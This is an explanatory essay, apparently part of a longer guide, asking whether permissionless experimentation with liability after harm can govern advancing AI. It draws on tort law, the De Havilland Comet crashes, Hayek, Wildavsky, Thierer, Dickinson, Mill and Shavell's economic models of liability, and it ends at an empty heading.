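# Can permissionless experimentation with liability after harm govern rapidly advancing technology?

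## What is permissionless experimentation with liability afterwards, and when should it work?

Permissionless experimentation with liability afterwards is an approach to governing new technology. By default, people may develop and use a technology without prior official approval, but they have a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens, known as ex post liability. The approach comes from classical liberalism, the political tradition that prefers individual freedom under general laws to direction by officials. Its defenders apply it to artificial intelligence as they did to earlier inventions. The hardest cases in AI concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

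The main alternative is prior permission, also called ex ante approval or licensing, which forbids an activity until an authority approves it. Most countries treat new medicines this way. The inventor must first convince an official that the product is safe enough, and until then neither its benefits nor its harms occur. Under permissionless experimentation, the inventor can go ahead without approval, and the burden of proof falls on anyone who objects, who must show that harm has happened or is about to happen.

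Advocates writing in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large society of computer scientists, contrast two approaches. Under the "precautionary principle", governments set limits or bans in advance because the risks look too great. Under "permissionless innovation", most projects proceed and the authorities step in only afterwards. The advocates think permissionless innovation should govern most AI, chiefly because they expect large benefits from AI and count delay as a harm in itself.

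A third possibility is freedom with no liability at all, which is easy to end up with by accident. The same advocates rely on the courts to discipline bad actors through product-defect law, contract law, class actions and other remedies. But they also want governments to keep and extend immunities for intermediaries, so that a company is not liable for what third parties do with its service. American social media companies already have such protection under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. There may be good reasons for an immunity, most obviously free speech, but it removes the liability that is supposed to follow harm. Defenders of the approach therefore cannot rely on the courts to make an immune company careful.

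### The legal ideas

Suppose a small firm tests a new kind of battery in a shed, without needing anyone's approval, and the battery catches fire and burns down the neighbour's barn. The neighbour can sue in tort, the branch of law that lets someone who has been wronged claim a remedy from whoever wronged them, even without a contract between them or a criminal charge.

Whether the neighbour wins depends on the standard of liability. Under negligence, the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, for example by leaving the battery charging overnight with nobody watching. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Courts have long applied strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and many countries apply a version of it to the makers of defective products. The choice matters for new technology because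 at the start nobody quite knows what reasonable care consists of, and a firm that follows the best practice of its day can still burn down the barn.

Under either standard the neighbour must prove causation. In an ordinary civil case, this usually means showing that, more likely than not, the barn would not have burned without the battery. Courts also refuse claims for consequences too remote from the original act.

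If the barn was worth $200,000, the neighbour receives $200,000 in compensatory damages, which make good the victim's loss. Punitive damages go beyond that loss to punish or deter. American courts award them for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness, and many other legal systems hardly use them. If the neighbour learns that the firm plans to repeat the test next week, the neighbour can also ask for an injunction, a court order to stop doing something (or, less often, to do it). An injunction can come before any harm, but unlike a requirement for prior permission, it depends on somebody coming forward with evidence of a particular threat, and the firm may carry on until a judge agrees.

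Economists would call the burned barn an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the activity and that the firm would otherwise ignore. Liability makes the firm pay that cost, which on the standard economic model makes it careful. But if the smoke also slightly pollutes the air of the whole valley, the damage there may exceed the value of the barn, yet no resident will have lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Clean air is a commons, a resource that many people share and no one owns, and so is the security of widely used software.

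### Feedback and correction: the De Havilland Comet

The approach relies on feedback and correction, in which people notice harm, trace it to someone, make that party pay, and then behave more safely. The De Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers on a scheduled service, is a very good example of people noticing harm, tracing it and behaving more safely, but a rather poor example of making someone pay.

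The Comet is also not an example of permissionless entry. According to Lord Cohen's public inquiry (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP*, 1955), Britain's Air Registration Board wrote the technical requirements and examined the aircraft on the minister's behalf, and the Comet had a full certificate of airworthiness before its first passengers boarded on 2 May 1952.

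The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to hold roughly 50% more pressure than usual. Every flight pressurized the cabin and then released the pressure. Metal that can bear a steady load can crack under a smaller load that is repeatedly applied and removed, which engineers call fatigue. The rules required a cabin designed for twice the working pressure. De Havilland's designers designed for two and a half times and tested to twice. They believed, as the Board did, that a cabin that survived double pressure would not fail from fatigue in service.

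On 2 May 1953 a Comet broke up in a violent storm near Calcutta, and 43 people died. An Indian court blamed the gusts or the pilot's handling of the aircraft in them, and Lord Cohen's inquiry later saw no sufficient reason to doubt that finding. On 10 January 1954 another Comet broke up in good weather off Elba with 35 people aboard. The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation, immediately stopped its Comet passenger flights without waiting for an order. A committee of engineers from the airline, the manufacturer and the Board then considered every cause it could imagine, of which fire seemed the most likely. The committee worried about fatigue in the wings but hardly at all about fatigue in the cabin, because a test section of cabin had survived about 18,000 pressurisations the year before. The engineers modified everything they suspected, and two official boards advised the minister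 that flights could resume. They resumed on 23 March, with the cause still unknown. Sixteen days later a third Comet fell into the sea near Naples, and 21 people died.

This time the minister withdrew the certificate, and a government laboratory, the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, investigated. Its engineers put the cabin of a complete Comet in a tank of water and pumped the pressure up and down to imitate flights. Had they used air, a bursting cabin would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The aircraft had made 1,230 pressurised flights in service, and after another 1,830 simulated flights in the tank, the cabin tore open from the corner of a window. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples one 900. The engineers were not surprised that a single cause could produce this spread, because under high stress the lives of nominally identical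 structures vary by a factor of nine or more.

The wreckage was consistent with the tank test. The Royal Navy searched the seabed off Elba with television cameras, and an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof containing two windows for radio aerials. The first fracture had begun near the rear window, probably at the edge of a bolt hole by its corner. Lord Cohen concluded that the stress around the corners of the windows and other openings was too high for the cabin to last. The stress at the edge of a window probably exceeded 40,000 pounds per square inch in normal flight, and the metal breaks at about 65,000. He said only that the same cause was possible for the Naples crash, where the wreck lay too deep to recover.

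The FAA's case study *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* gives the fullest explanation of why De Havilland's own test missed this. The company ran its fatigue test on a section of cabin that it had already loaded to double the normal pressure. That load had permanently changed the metal at the most stressed points, making it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in any Comet that carried passengers. The test section lasted about six times as long as the real cabin did in the tank.

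The inquiry's finding concerned the level of stress around every opening in the cabin, and the crack at Elba started in the roof. Popular accounts attribute the crashes to square passenger windows. This has some basis because stress was concentrated at the corners, and the FAA still attributes the high stresses to "squarish" corners. Michael Nielsen also blamed the windows in *Which Future?* (2026), an essay on the risks of transformative technology, where he called the crashes "brutally effective feedback". A month later he added a correction withdrawing the point about the windows.

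De Havilland promised to use thicker metal and to strengthen and redesign the windows and other openings. The Board decided to require tank tests of complete cabins and at least two airframes of each new prototype, one of them only for fatigue testing. From July 1956, British rules required the fatigue test to use a cabin that had not already been through strength tests, because De Havilland had been misled by testing one that had. After four years, the Comet returned to airline service as the Comet 4, and other manufacturers learned from the original Comet's failure how pressurised cabins age.

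Lawyers for the estates of both Elba pilots and several passengers appeared at the inquiry, but Lord Cohen found no party negligent. De Havilland had followed what was then considered good engineering practice. An inquiry does not decide claims for damages, but on these findings a negligence suit against the company would have been unlikely to succeed. Strict liability might still have made it pay. The heavier penalty was probably commercial, because De Havilland lost its certificate, and with it its lead, just as Boeing and others were bringing out their own jets. Nielsen therefore treats the Comet as a case of the market supplying safety. This is half right at best, because a navy, a state laboratory and a licensing board did much of the work.

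### What the approach needs

The Comet and the legal ideas suggest six conditions. When they hold, we have good reason to expect permissionless experimentation with liability afterwards to work.

1. Somebody notices the harm. Nobody can overlook an airliner falling into the sea. Nielsen contrasts aviation with asbestos and cigarettes, where the damage took so long to appear that buyers could not see what they were paying.

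2. The victims can trace it to a particular party. For the Comet this took a purpose-built tank and the recovery of about 70 per cent of the Elba aircraft, and even then the Board's chief technical officer told the inquiry that he was not entirely satisfied that fatigue was the cause. Few private claimants could have paid for such an investigation.

3. That party can pay. A defendant whose assets are smaller than the harm it may have to pay for is judgment-proof: it has no more to lose from a huge disaster than from one just large enough to bankrupt it. Insurance can help, up to the point of an uninsurable risk, a risk of loss so large that neither the injurer nor any insurer could pay for it.

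4. Courts and firms react before worse harm follows. Speed alone is not enough. After Elba everyone reacted quickly and fixed the wrong things. The kindest form of warning is a near miss, a limited harm that shows a much larger one was possible, but people still have to read it correctly. De Havilland's 1953 test had ended with a fatigue crack at the corner of a window, and the engineers took comfort from how long it had needed to appear.

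5. People can survive the error. The three Comet crashes killed 99 people, and the industry went on to learn from them. Nielsen recalls two calculations about thermonuclear weapons that show what is at stake in this condition. Physicists in 1946 worked out that such an explosion would not set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and they were right. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo test expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. The second mistake caused deaths and an international incident. A mistake in the first calculation would have left nobody to correct it.

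6. No defendant stands above the law. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation published an inquiry that had examined, among other things, whether its own minister had been right to let the Comets fly again. It cleared him, but it was free to do otherwise.

The questions that follow test each condition, first against earlier technologies and then against AI. A technology that fails one condition does not necessarily need a licence, because some failures have narrower remedies, such as compulsory insurance for firms that could not otherwise pay damages.

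Neither side of the argument wants a pure system, in which everything needs permission or nothing does. The advocates in Communications of the ACM accept that some applications, such as "killer robots", may call for real control, and they would allow targeted legal measures for the hardest problems. Somebody who wants licences for the most powerful AI models can be content to leave a program that sorts photographs of restaurant meals unlicensed. The two sides disagree about the default rule, which applies before any official has looked at a technology, and about how much evidence an exception should require. A new model from a frontier developer is hard for both sides to handle because most customers will use it as an ordinary product, while a few may find something in it that nobody had thought to test for.

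## Why would free experimentation work better than prior permission?

Defenders of permissionless experimentation usually argue that nobody knows in advance which inventions will work, that bans do harm that nobody sees, that regulators have interests of their own, and that people have a right to act without asking. These four arguments should be considered separately because a reader can reject one and accept the others, and because they do not all support the same rule.

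### Nobody knows in advance what will work

Friedrich Hayek, the economist this tradition relies on most, argued in 1945 that no single person or office has all the knowledge an economy depends on. A ministry could in principle collect the scientific part, but not what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle this week or how much risk a family will accept for a cheaper journey. People often do not know such things about themselves until they have to choose.

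In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that a legislature writing the best possible rules for driverless cars would have to know what the sensors and software can do, which is already hard. It would also need to know how drivers in each town treat traffic rules, how much danger each driver will accept for convenience, and what the local roads and weather are like. He also gives the example of fire insurance for his new house. Neither he nor anyone else knew the right amount for him until he decided how much to buy. He thinks better computers won't help, because no central body, "however advanced its AI", can collect preferences that people haven't formed yet.

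Hayek later compared competition between firms to a race, which we hold because we do not know who will win. He thought that we discover facts through competition that would otherwise stay unknown, including which products are worth making. A licensing authority has to decide which products to allow before they have competed.

The philosopher Karl Popper came to a similar view from the theory of knowledge. He held that we learn by trying things and finding out where they go wrong, so a society should reform itself in steps small enough that people can compare the results with what they expected and reverse the step if necessary. When a government remakes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. But Popper was writing about governments, and his argument supports permissionless experimentation less than it might seem to. A legislature that passes a modest licensing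 rule, watches it for five years and repeals it if it fails is following his advice, while a company that releases a new system to a hundred million people in a week arguably isn't.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky criticized "trial without error", the demand that nobody introduce a technology before solving the problems it will create. He argued that trial and error accepts small dangers to avoid or soften large ones. If society forbids the small dangers, it loses the chance to learn from them and keeps the old hazards that a new product might have replaced.

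Wildavsky also distinguished anticipation from resilience. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his book, quotes his definition of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Resilience is the ability to withstand unforeseen harm, learn from it and recover in better shape. Money spent on anticipation protects people only from dangers that somebody predicted. Resilience draws on general resources such as wealth, skill and spare capacity, which are useful whatever happens.

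All this gives us good reason to expect a regulator to misjudge inventions, but much less reason to expect good results from leaving inventors alone, because they are ignorant too, especially about side effects. Ulrich Witt makes this point against Hayek in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013), arguing that competition to innovate has inherently unpredictable consequences, so nobody can be sure that it serves the common good. Markets are a very good way to find out what buyers will pay for, but unless somebody sues, a product's effects on other people may never be discovered. The case for free experimentation based on regulators' ignorance therefore assumes that errors come to light and are small enough to survive.

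### The cost of what never gets made

If an official approves a medicine that kills people, their families will know whom to blame, but if the official delays one that would have saved people, their families never learn that the delay did any harm. This almost invisible harm is central to the policy analyst Adam Thierer's case for free experimentation, which he made in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) and applied to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022).

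Thierer argues that firms learn by making a product, discovering its faults, and making the next one better and cheaper. A ban on the first version therefore also prevents later versions that might have been safe. He adds that rules written in advance forbid things that would have done no harm and miss unforeseen harms that only use can reveal.

Wildavsky also argued that wealth itself protects people. As the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* summarizes it, richer people can buy healthier food, live in safer neighbourhoods and see doctors more often. An expensive safety rule makes people poorer, so it may cause deaths somewhere else. Wildavsky concluded that a rule must, at a minimum, save more people than it kills. The institute, a free-market advocacy group, adds that many of America's more expensive regulations fail this test. Few regulators would object to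 the test, but they might dispute the institute's calculations.

The argument proves that losses from delay should be counted, but it doesn't establish how large they are. Economists can sometimes estimate them afterwards, as in the studies Dickinson cites of how the European Union's data-protection law affected new apps, but usually they cannot. He says no one knows whether laws against deceptive election deepfakes are worth the political parody they deter, which means no one knows that the parody was worth more, either. Given this uncertainty, an advocate of allowing experiments without prior permission has to presume that most new technologies are beneficial and pose little risk. That is probably true, but because it is a claim about the average invention, it supports a default rule better than it supports a decision about an unusual technology.

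### What regulators do with the power

Even a regulator who knew enough might not act on that knowledge. Dickinson draws on public choice theory, the branch of economics that assumes officials and legislators respond to incentives as other people do. Its best-known claim about regulation is capture, in which the regulated industry comes to control its regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and have it run for their own benefit. A large company may gain or lose a fortune from one clause of a bill, while each voter has only a few dollars at stake and little reason to read the bill. Officials regulating new technology must also ask the industry how its products work.

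Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A wealthy property developer was funding a ballot measure on privacy, and legislators hurried through their own law to head it off, using some language from lobbyists. The state's attorney general expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of compliance costs. Dickinson admits that the law gave users new rights and prompted other jurisdictions to consider similar ones, but still concludes that the realistic alternative to the status quo is "whatever Google might wish the law to be". A later case shows the burden on small firms more clearly. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, which the largest could afford to do, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small network, said it did not have the means to comply.

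Bad rules are also hard to take back. A legislature that acts early has to guess, and once the guess is in a statute, people must obey it even if it was wrong. As Dickinson puts it, "Error becomes law". Thierer cites a 2017 survey in which the consultancy Deloitte found that 68 per cent of American federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 per cent had been updated only once. The survey does not show whether they needed updating.

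Dickinson's case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law from the 1980s. It forbade people to exceed their authorized access to a computer, and as computers spread, prosecutors and companies tried to apply that phrase to breaches of office policies and website terms. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for private reasons had not broken this law, since he was entitled to use the database. The majority observed that the government's reading would have made it a crime to embellish an online dating profile. This history is a good warning about narrow statutes, but it also slightly weakens the argument for relying on judges, because the lower courts had disagreed about the phrase for decades.

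Dickinson accuses reformers of the "Nirvana fallacy", the economist Harold Demsetz's name for comparing an imperfect reality with an unattainable ideal. The accusation is fair, but it also applies to anyone who compares real regulators with ideal courts. In practice, plaintiffs run out of money, and companies lobby for caps on damages and immunity from suit. The argument from incentives shows that officials will abuse or waste some of the power we give them, and it is strongest against licensing, where an established firm gains most from keeping rivals out. To prove that liability works better, its defenders need to compare courts and regulators as they actually operate.

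### The general law that already applies

Dickinson would instead govern new technology through the common law, the general rules that judges build up case by case. Negligence, fraud and trespass concern relations between people, so it matters little what tool the defendant used. His test case is defamation, which depends on whether the defendant published the words and was at fault. It can therefore apply when a chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal, even though no person wrote the words. A mistake in making or running a machine can count as fault. In 1983 a Georgia court dealt with a telephone company that had printed a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear".

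He admits that AI also raises harder cases. If a driverless car swerves to avoid an obstacle that does not exist, nobody may be able to say whether the cause lay in the code, the training data or some interaction between systems. He finds several answers in existing law:

- The court can leave the loss where it fell, so that victims who cannot prove fault rely on their own insurance.
- It can impose strict liability, as it already does for manufacturing defects.
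- It can apply the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") and presume carelessness from the kind of accident it was, which leaves the defendant to prove otherwise. In 2013 a federal judge allowed claims over suddenly accelerating Toyotas to go forward although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software fault with certainty.
- It can adopt a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis and call an AI system reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all those, human and machine, who do the same task.

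Dickinson does not choose among the possible answers, and he treats their number as evidence that the law is resilient. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety might disagree, because it would pay nothing under the first answer and for everything under the second. The first answer also breaks the sequence of feedback and correction, since a firm that never pays has no legal reason to change. His argument does establish that a technology without its own statute is still subject to law. It does not establish that judges can settle on an answer before the technology has moved on, which depends on the speed of courts.

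Dickinson prefers general rules, so he objects to Section 230 immunity, which gives online companies a protection that offline ones lack. His allies in Communications of the ACM want to keep and extend that immunity. On this point he defends liability after harm more consistently than they do.

### Liberty as a right

A person can believe that regulators are wise, honest and well informed, and still think they should not stop an inventor who is harming nobody. John Stuart Mill made the classic case for this view in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that the only good reason for society to use force against one of its members is "to prevent harm to others". Society may argue or plead with someone for his own good, but may not compel him. Mill also argued that as long as people do not know the best way to live, they should be free to try different "experiments of living", short of injury to others,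 so that anyone can see how each turns out.

Modern defenders apply the idea to AI. Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society* argues that the freedoms to innovate, to speak and to choose what one uses are at stake. It also cites rules that the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool proposed in 1983 for electronic communication, including that enforcement must come after the fact and that the would-be regulator bears the burden of proof. Pool had speech in mind, where the case against prior restraint is unusually strong, so his rules may be better suited to a chatbot that writes essays than to one that operates machinery.

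This is the only one of the four arguments that does not depend on results, which makes it hard to refute but also limits its reach. The harm principle allows society to prevent harm, so it does not oblige anyone to wait until harm has occurred. In the last chapter of the essay, Mill went further. He wrote that selling goods to the public is a social act within society's jurisdiction, and he defended free trade on the separate ground that it gives better results. For poisons, which people buy for innocent purposes as well as for murder, he rejected a general requirement for a doctor's certificate, which comes close to prior permission, but accepted warning labels and a register of buyers. The argument therefore firmly supports a right to experiment on oneself or with willing partners, but a right to expose strangers to risk and pay them later needs a further argument that Mill did not supply.

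### The precautionary reply

The opposing view is the precautionary principle. In a well-known version, written at a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even when science has not fully established cause and effect. Thierer quotes this statement but defines the principle more strictly, as a demand that creators prove their technology will not cause "any theoretical harms". Some people hold the stricter version, but many advocates of permissionless experimentation could accept the milder one, which is only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing.

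The principle has two good arguments behind it. The first is that some errors are irreversible. A country that bans something harmless can lift the ban ten years later and recover at least part of what it lost, but it cannot bring back a species wiped out by something it permitted. It therefore makes sense to take more care to avoid the irreversible mistake. The second is that the person who creates a risk should bear the burden of proof, because that person expects to profit from it and usually knows most about it, while the people who may suffer often do not know that it exists. The Wingspread participants concluded that the proponent of an activity should bear this burden, whereas Pool, as we saw, put it on the regulator.

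The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Every course of action, including inaction, carries some risk of harm, so a principle that forbids anything that might do harm forbids every option. A government that blocks nuclear power because of possible accidents may end up burning more coal, which also kills people. A regulator who holds back a drug until it is proven safe exposes patients to the disease. Strong precaution seems to give guidance only because people notice one risk and forget the other. Sunstein thinks they usually notice the one that is new, vivid or easy to imagine.

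This objection defeats the strong precautionary principle. But it supports permissionless experimentation less than its advocates sometimes suppose, because it requires counting the risks of every option, and prior permission is one of the options. Irreversibility also still matters, since a course that risks a permanent loss is more dangerous than one that risks a bad decade. Sunstein accepted this and proposed a narrower principle of precaution for catastrophes whose probability nobody can reliably estimate.

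### Where the advocates make exceptions

Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, although he thought resilience was usually better. Ten years earlier, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), which he wrote with Sanford Weiner, had described a situation in which "the slightest error could ramify throughout the system to cause catastrophe". People in that situation would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. But the paper was describing a society that had lost confidence in its institutions or surroundings, and such a society may be mistaken about how fragile it is.

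He was slow to concede that a particular technology qualified. On 1 April 1979, four days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, he wrote in a letter to the editor of American Scientist, *Trial Without Error*, that he did not think the accident had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He also distrusted the argument that no dose of a chemical is safe, which he called superb as rhetoric, because it would let officials forbid any trial of a new substance by saying that an error might be catastrophic.

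Wildavsky's view was that prevention makes most sense when people can say what will go wrong and know how to stop it. His exception should therefore cover a case where testers find that a particular AI model gives usable help to someone making a dangerous virus. It would not cover a general fear that advanced AI will end badly, and he would probably have told people with that fear to build up resilience. That advice is sound for any disaster that leaves enough people and resources for a recovery.

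Thierer proposes something closer to a legal test. He would reserve the most extreme precautionary controls for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, or that directly threaten life and limb. The "or" leaves unclear how many of these criteria a harm must meet. If one is enough, the exception is very wide, since cars and kitchen knives threaten life and limb. If a harm must meet most of them, the exception leaves out any catastrophe that has not yet happened, because nobody can show that it is highly probable. His examples suggest the looser reading. He thinks that autonomous weapons pass the test and that police use of some profiling algorithms may already do so. He also accepts limits on civilian nuclear and chemical technology because misusing it would be dangerous.

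He then says that the vast majority of AI technologies are nothing like this, and that we should not treat most innovations as hand grenades. This is surely true of most applications. But shopkeepers and hackers can use the same frontier model, so a test that sorts technologies by their use cannot classify the model itself. On his own terms, chemicals seem the right comparison, and the exception would cover a frontier model once somebody had shown that its misuse posed a comparable danger. He expects the critics to show this through proper risk analysis, but the developer holds much of the evidence they would need.

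Dickinson closes his article with four principles for governing technology, none of which makes an exception for catastrophe. He argues that innovation should proceed "unless and until it demonstrably causes harm", and that the law will then hold the innovator accountable for any compensable harm. The limit to compensable harm matters because some harms are too large for anyone to compensate.

Other classical liberals have moved towards an exception. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* discusses Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration who wrote its largely hands-off AI Action Plan. Ball says he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", but he wrote a newspaper article with Ben Buchanan, his counterpart under President Biden, in favour of "appropriate guardrails", above all against catastrophic risk. Many of his former allies denounced him as a turncoat,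 although the published work of both Wildavsky and Thierer allowed for what he proposed.

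## Does liability make innovators careful, and does it also deter innovation?

Around 1970, Guido Calabresi, Richard Posner and other legal scholars began to work out how the prospect of paying for harm should change people's behaviour. Economists later expressed their ideas mathematically and, more recently, looked for the predicted effects in accident and patent records.

### How liability should produce care

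Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, starts with an injurer who spends an amount x on care. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as the injurer spends more, quickly at first and then more slowly. An accident does harm h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x)h,

which is the cost of the care plus the harm to expect after taking it.

Suppose the firm that tests batteries in a shed next to a $200,000 barn can choose between three levels of care for each test:

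| Care | Cost of care, x | Chance of fire, p(x) | Expected harm, p(x)h | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Watchman | $3,000 | 4% | $8,000 | $11,000 |
| Watchman and steel enclosure | $8,000 | 2% | $4,000 | $12,000 |

The best choice is to hire only the watchman, who costs $3,000 and prevents $12,000 of expected harm. Adding the enclosure would cost another $5,000 and prevent only $4,000 more.

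Under strict liability, the firm bears the totals in the last column, so it hires the watchman. Under negligence, if the court requires a watchman, the firm also hires him, because it can then spend $3,000 and owe nothing more. The economist John Brown proved in 1973 that both rules lead to the best level of care, provided that the court sets the standard correctly. Under negligence, though, the neighbour rather than the firm bears the remaining $8,000 of risk.

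The best-known test of negligence in American law follows from the same reasoning. In January 1944 a tug's crew in New York harbour accidentally set a barge adrift, and it sank with a cargo of flour while its attendant was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept the attendant on board. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the injury it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than PL.

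In the model, one more precaution adds B to the cost of care and reduces expected harm by PL, where P is the reduction in the chance of an accident, so the total falls exactly when B is less than PL. The enclosure costs $5,000, which is less than the $8,000 of expected harm that remains with the watchman in place, but it would prevent only $4,000 of that harm, so the firm is right to leave it out. If the firm can adjust its spending dollar by dollar, it should stop when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, or −p′(x)h = 1.

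Under strict liability a court has to measure only the damage, while under negligence it must also work out what the firm should have done and find out what the firm did. Some kinds of care can't be included in the negligence standard because a court can't observe them. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Much of the care that goes into an AI model is similarly hard to observe. A judge can find out whether a developer ran a particular safety test, but will have more trouble telling whether the engineers searched thoroughly for failures they would have preferred not to find.

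The model also assumes that damages equal the harm, which is often untrue when someone dies. Courts tend to calculate damages for a death from lost earnings, so someone who kills a small child or a very old person may pay little. Shavell suggests adding a fine, paid to the state, so that the injurer pays for the whole loss.

### How strict liability also limits the activity

Even a careful firm does some harm if it acts often enough. Each battery test with a watchman costs society $3,000 for the watchman's wage and $8,000 in expected damage to the barn, or $11,000 in total. Under strict liability the firm pays both amounts, so it runs only tests worth more than $11,000 to it. Under negligence, a firm that hires the watchman has taken due care and pays only the wage, so it runs any test worth more than $3,000 to it. It therefore runs a test worth $5,000, which leaves society $6,000 worse off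 on average. If b(z) is the firm's benefit from running z tests, then under strict liability it stops when the benefit of one more test, b′(z), equals the wage plus the expected damage, x + p(x)h. Under negligence it stops when b′(z) equals the wage alone, x.

Shavell (1980) introduced this distinction between the level of care and the level of activity in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. He pointed out that a careful motorist who will not have to pay for accidents may drive "on a mere whim", although each extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. For an AI developer, the level of activity includes whether it builds a model at all and how widely it releases it.

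The law professor Gabriel Weil expects courts applying negligence law to ask whether AI companies used well-established safety techniques, but not whether anyone should have built the system given how little people knew about controlling it. He compares this to car accidents in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). When someone driving a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It does not ask whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. Strict liability would make the AI company itself consider whether to build the system.

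American courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues for keeping the first requirement but dropping the second, because it exempts common activities such as hunting and construction however dangerous they are. A court following the current rule might hold the maker of an AI agent strictly liable while agents were uncommon, but stop once they became common, even though they could do far more harm by then.

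Strict liability also has a weakness, because victims affect the risk too. If drivers pay for every accident, pedestrians have less reason to avoid walking beside busy roads. The law can deny compensation to a pedestrian who steps out without looking, but a court can hardly decide how many miles a person ought to walk. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the two parties' care can give both the right incentives about how much of an activity to do. Strict liability is therefore best suited to harms that victims can do little to prevent, such as a plane crashing into a house or an AI agent stealing someone's identity.

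### When regulation does better

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation, one of which is who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which makes sense if the firm understands its product better than officials do. Frontier developers generally know more about their models than any regulator does, so this consideration favours liability for AI, though less so for dangers the developers don't understand either.

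Liability is also often cheaper to administer than regulation, because a regulator has to supervise even firms that will never hurt anyone, while courts are needed only after harm occurs. But some harms are expensive to litigate. If a factory's smoke harms millions of people slightly every day, measuring each person's loss in court could cost more than regulating its chimneys.

The other two considerations favour regulation. A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it, and so does a firm that expects not to be sued. Shavell gives the example of people exposed to an invisible, odourless carcinogen, who may not know they have grounds to sue. He concludes that liability suits the typical accident between private parties, but that the state should directly restrict many serious hazards to health and the environment.

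Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), showed that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers sometimes escape payment. Advocates of free experimentation tend to emphasise regulators' lack of knowledge and critics of AI companies tend to emphasise escape from payment, but in Shavell's framework both can be right about the same company.

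### Does liability change how people behave?

Economists have tested whether liability makes people careful by studying drivers. Starting with Massachusetts in 1971, some American states adopted no-fault car insurance. Under this system, a driver's own insurer pays for injuries no matter who caused the crash, and the victim can sue only if the injury exceeds a certain threshold. If liability makes drivers careful, limiting it should lead to more deaths.

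Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, found that no-fault raised traffic deaths by about 6%, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide. They used annual records from all fifty states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. Most no-fault states made insurance compulsory at the same time, and earlier studies had not separated the two changes. Cohen and Dehejia therefore estimated the effect of no-fault using only states and years with compulsory insurance or no-fault, and allowed for lasting differences between states and for national changes from year to year.

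Using only the four-year window around each change in the law left far fewer observations, and the estimated effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Earlier studies disagreed. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that no-fault increased deaths, Paul Zador and Adrian Lund reran her analysis on more years and found the opposite, and others found no effect. The 6% figure is therefore respectable evidence, but the size of the effect is not settled. A full assessment of no-fault would also count its savings in legal costs and the possibility that it compensates more victims.

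The result is a little surprising, because drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes, which put their own lives at risk. If a limit on lawsuits can affect even them, liability could matter even more to an AI company whose mistakes mainly hurt others. But car crashes are frequent enough for drivers and their insurers to estimate the cost of carelessness, while nobody has comparable records for a newly released AI model.

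Cohen and Dehejia also found evidence of moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. They estimated that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by about 2%. Requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance would help victims get paid, but it could make developers less careful unless insurers monitored them and charged the careless ones more.

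### Does liability stop people inventing?

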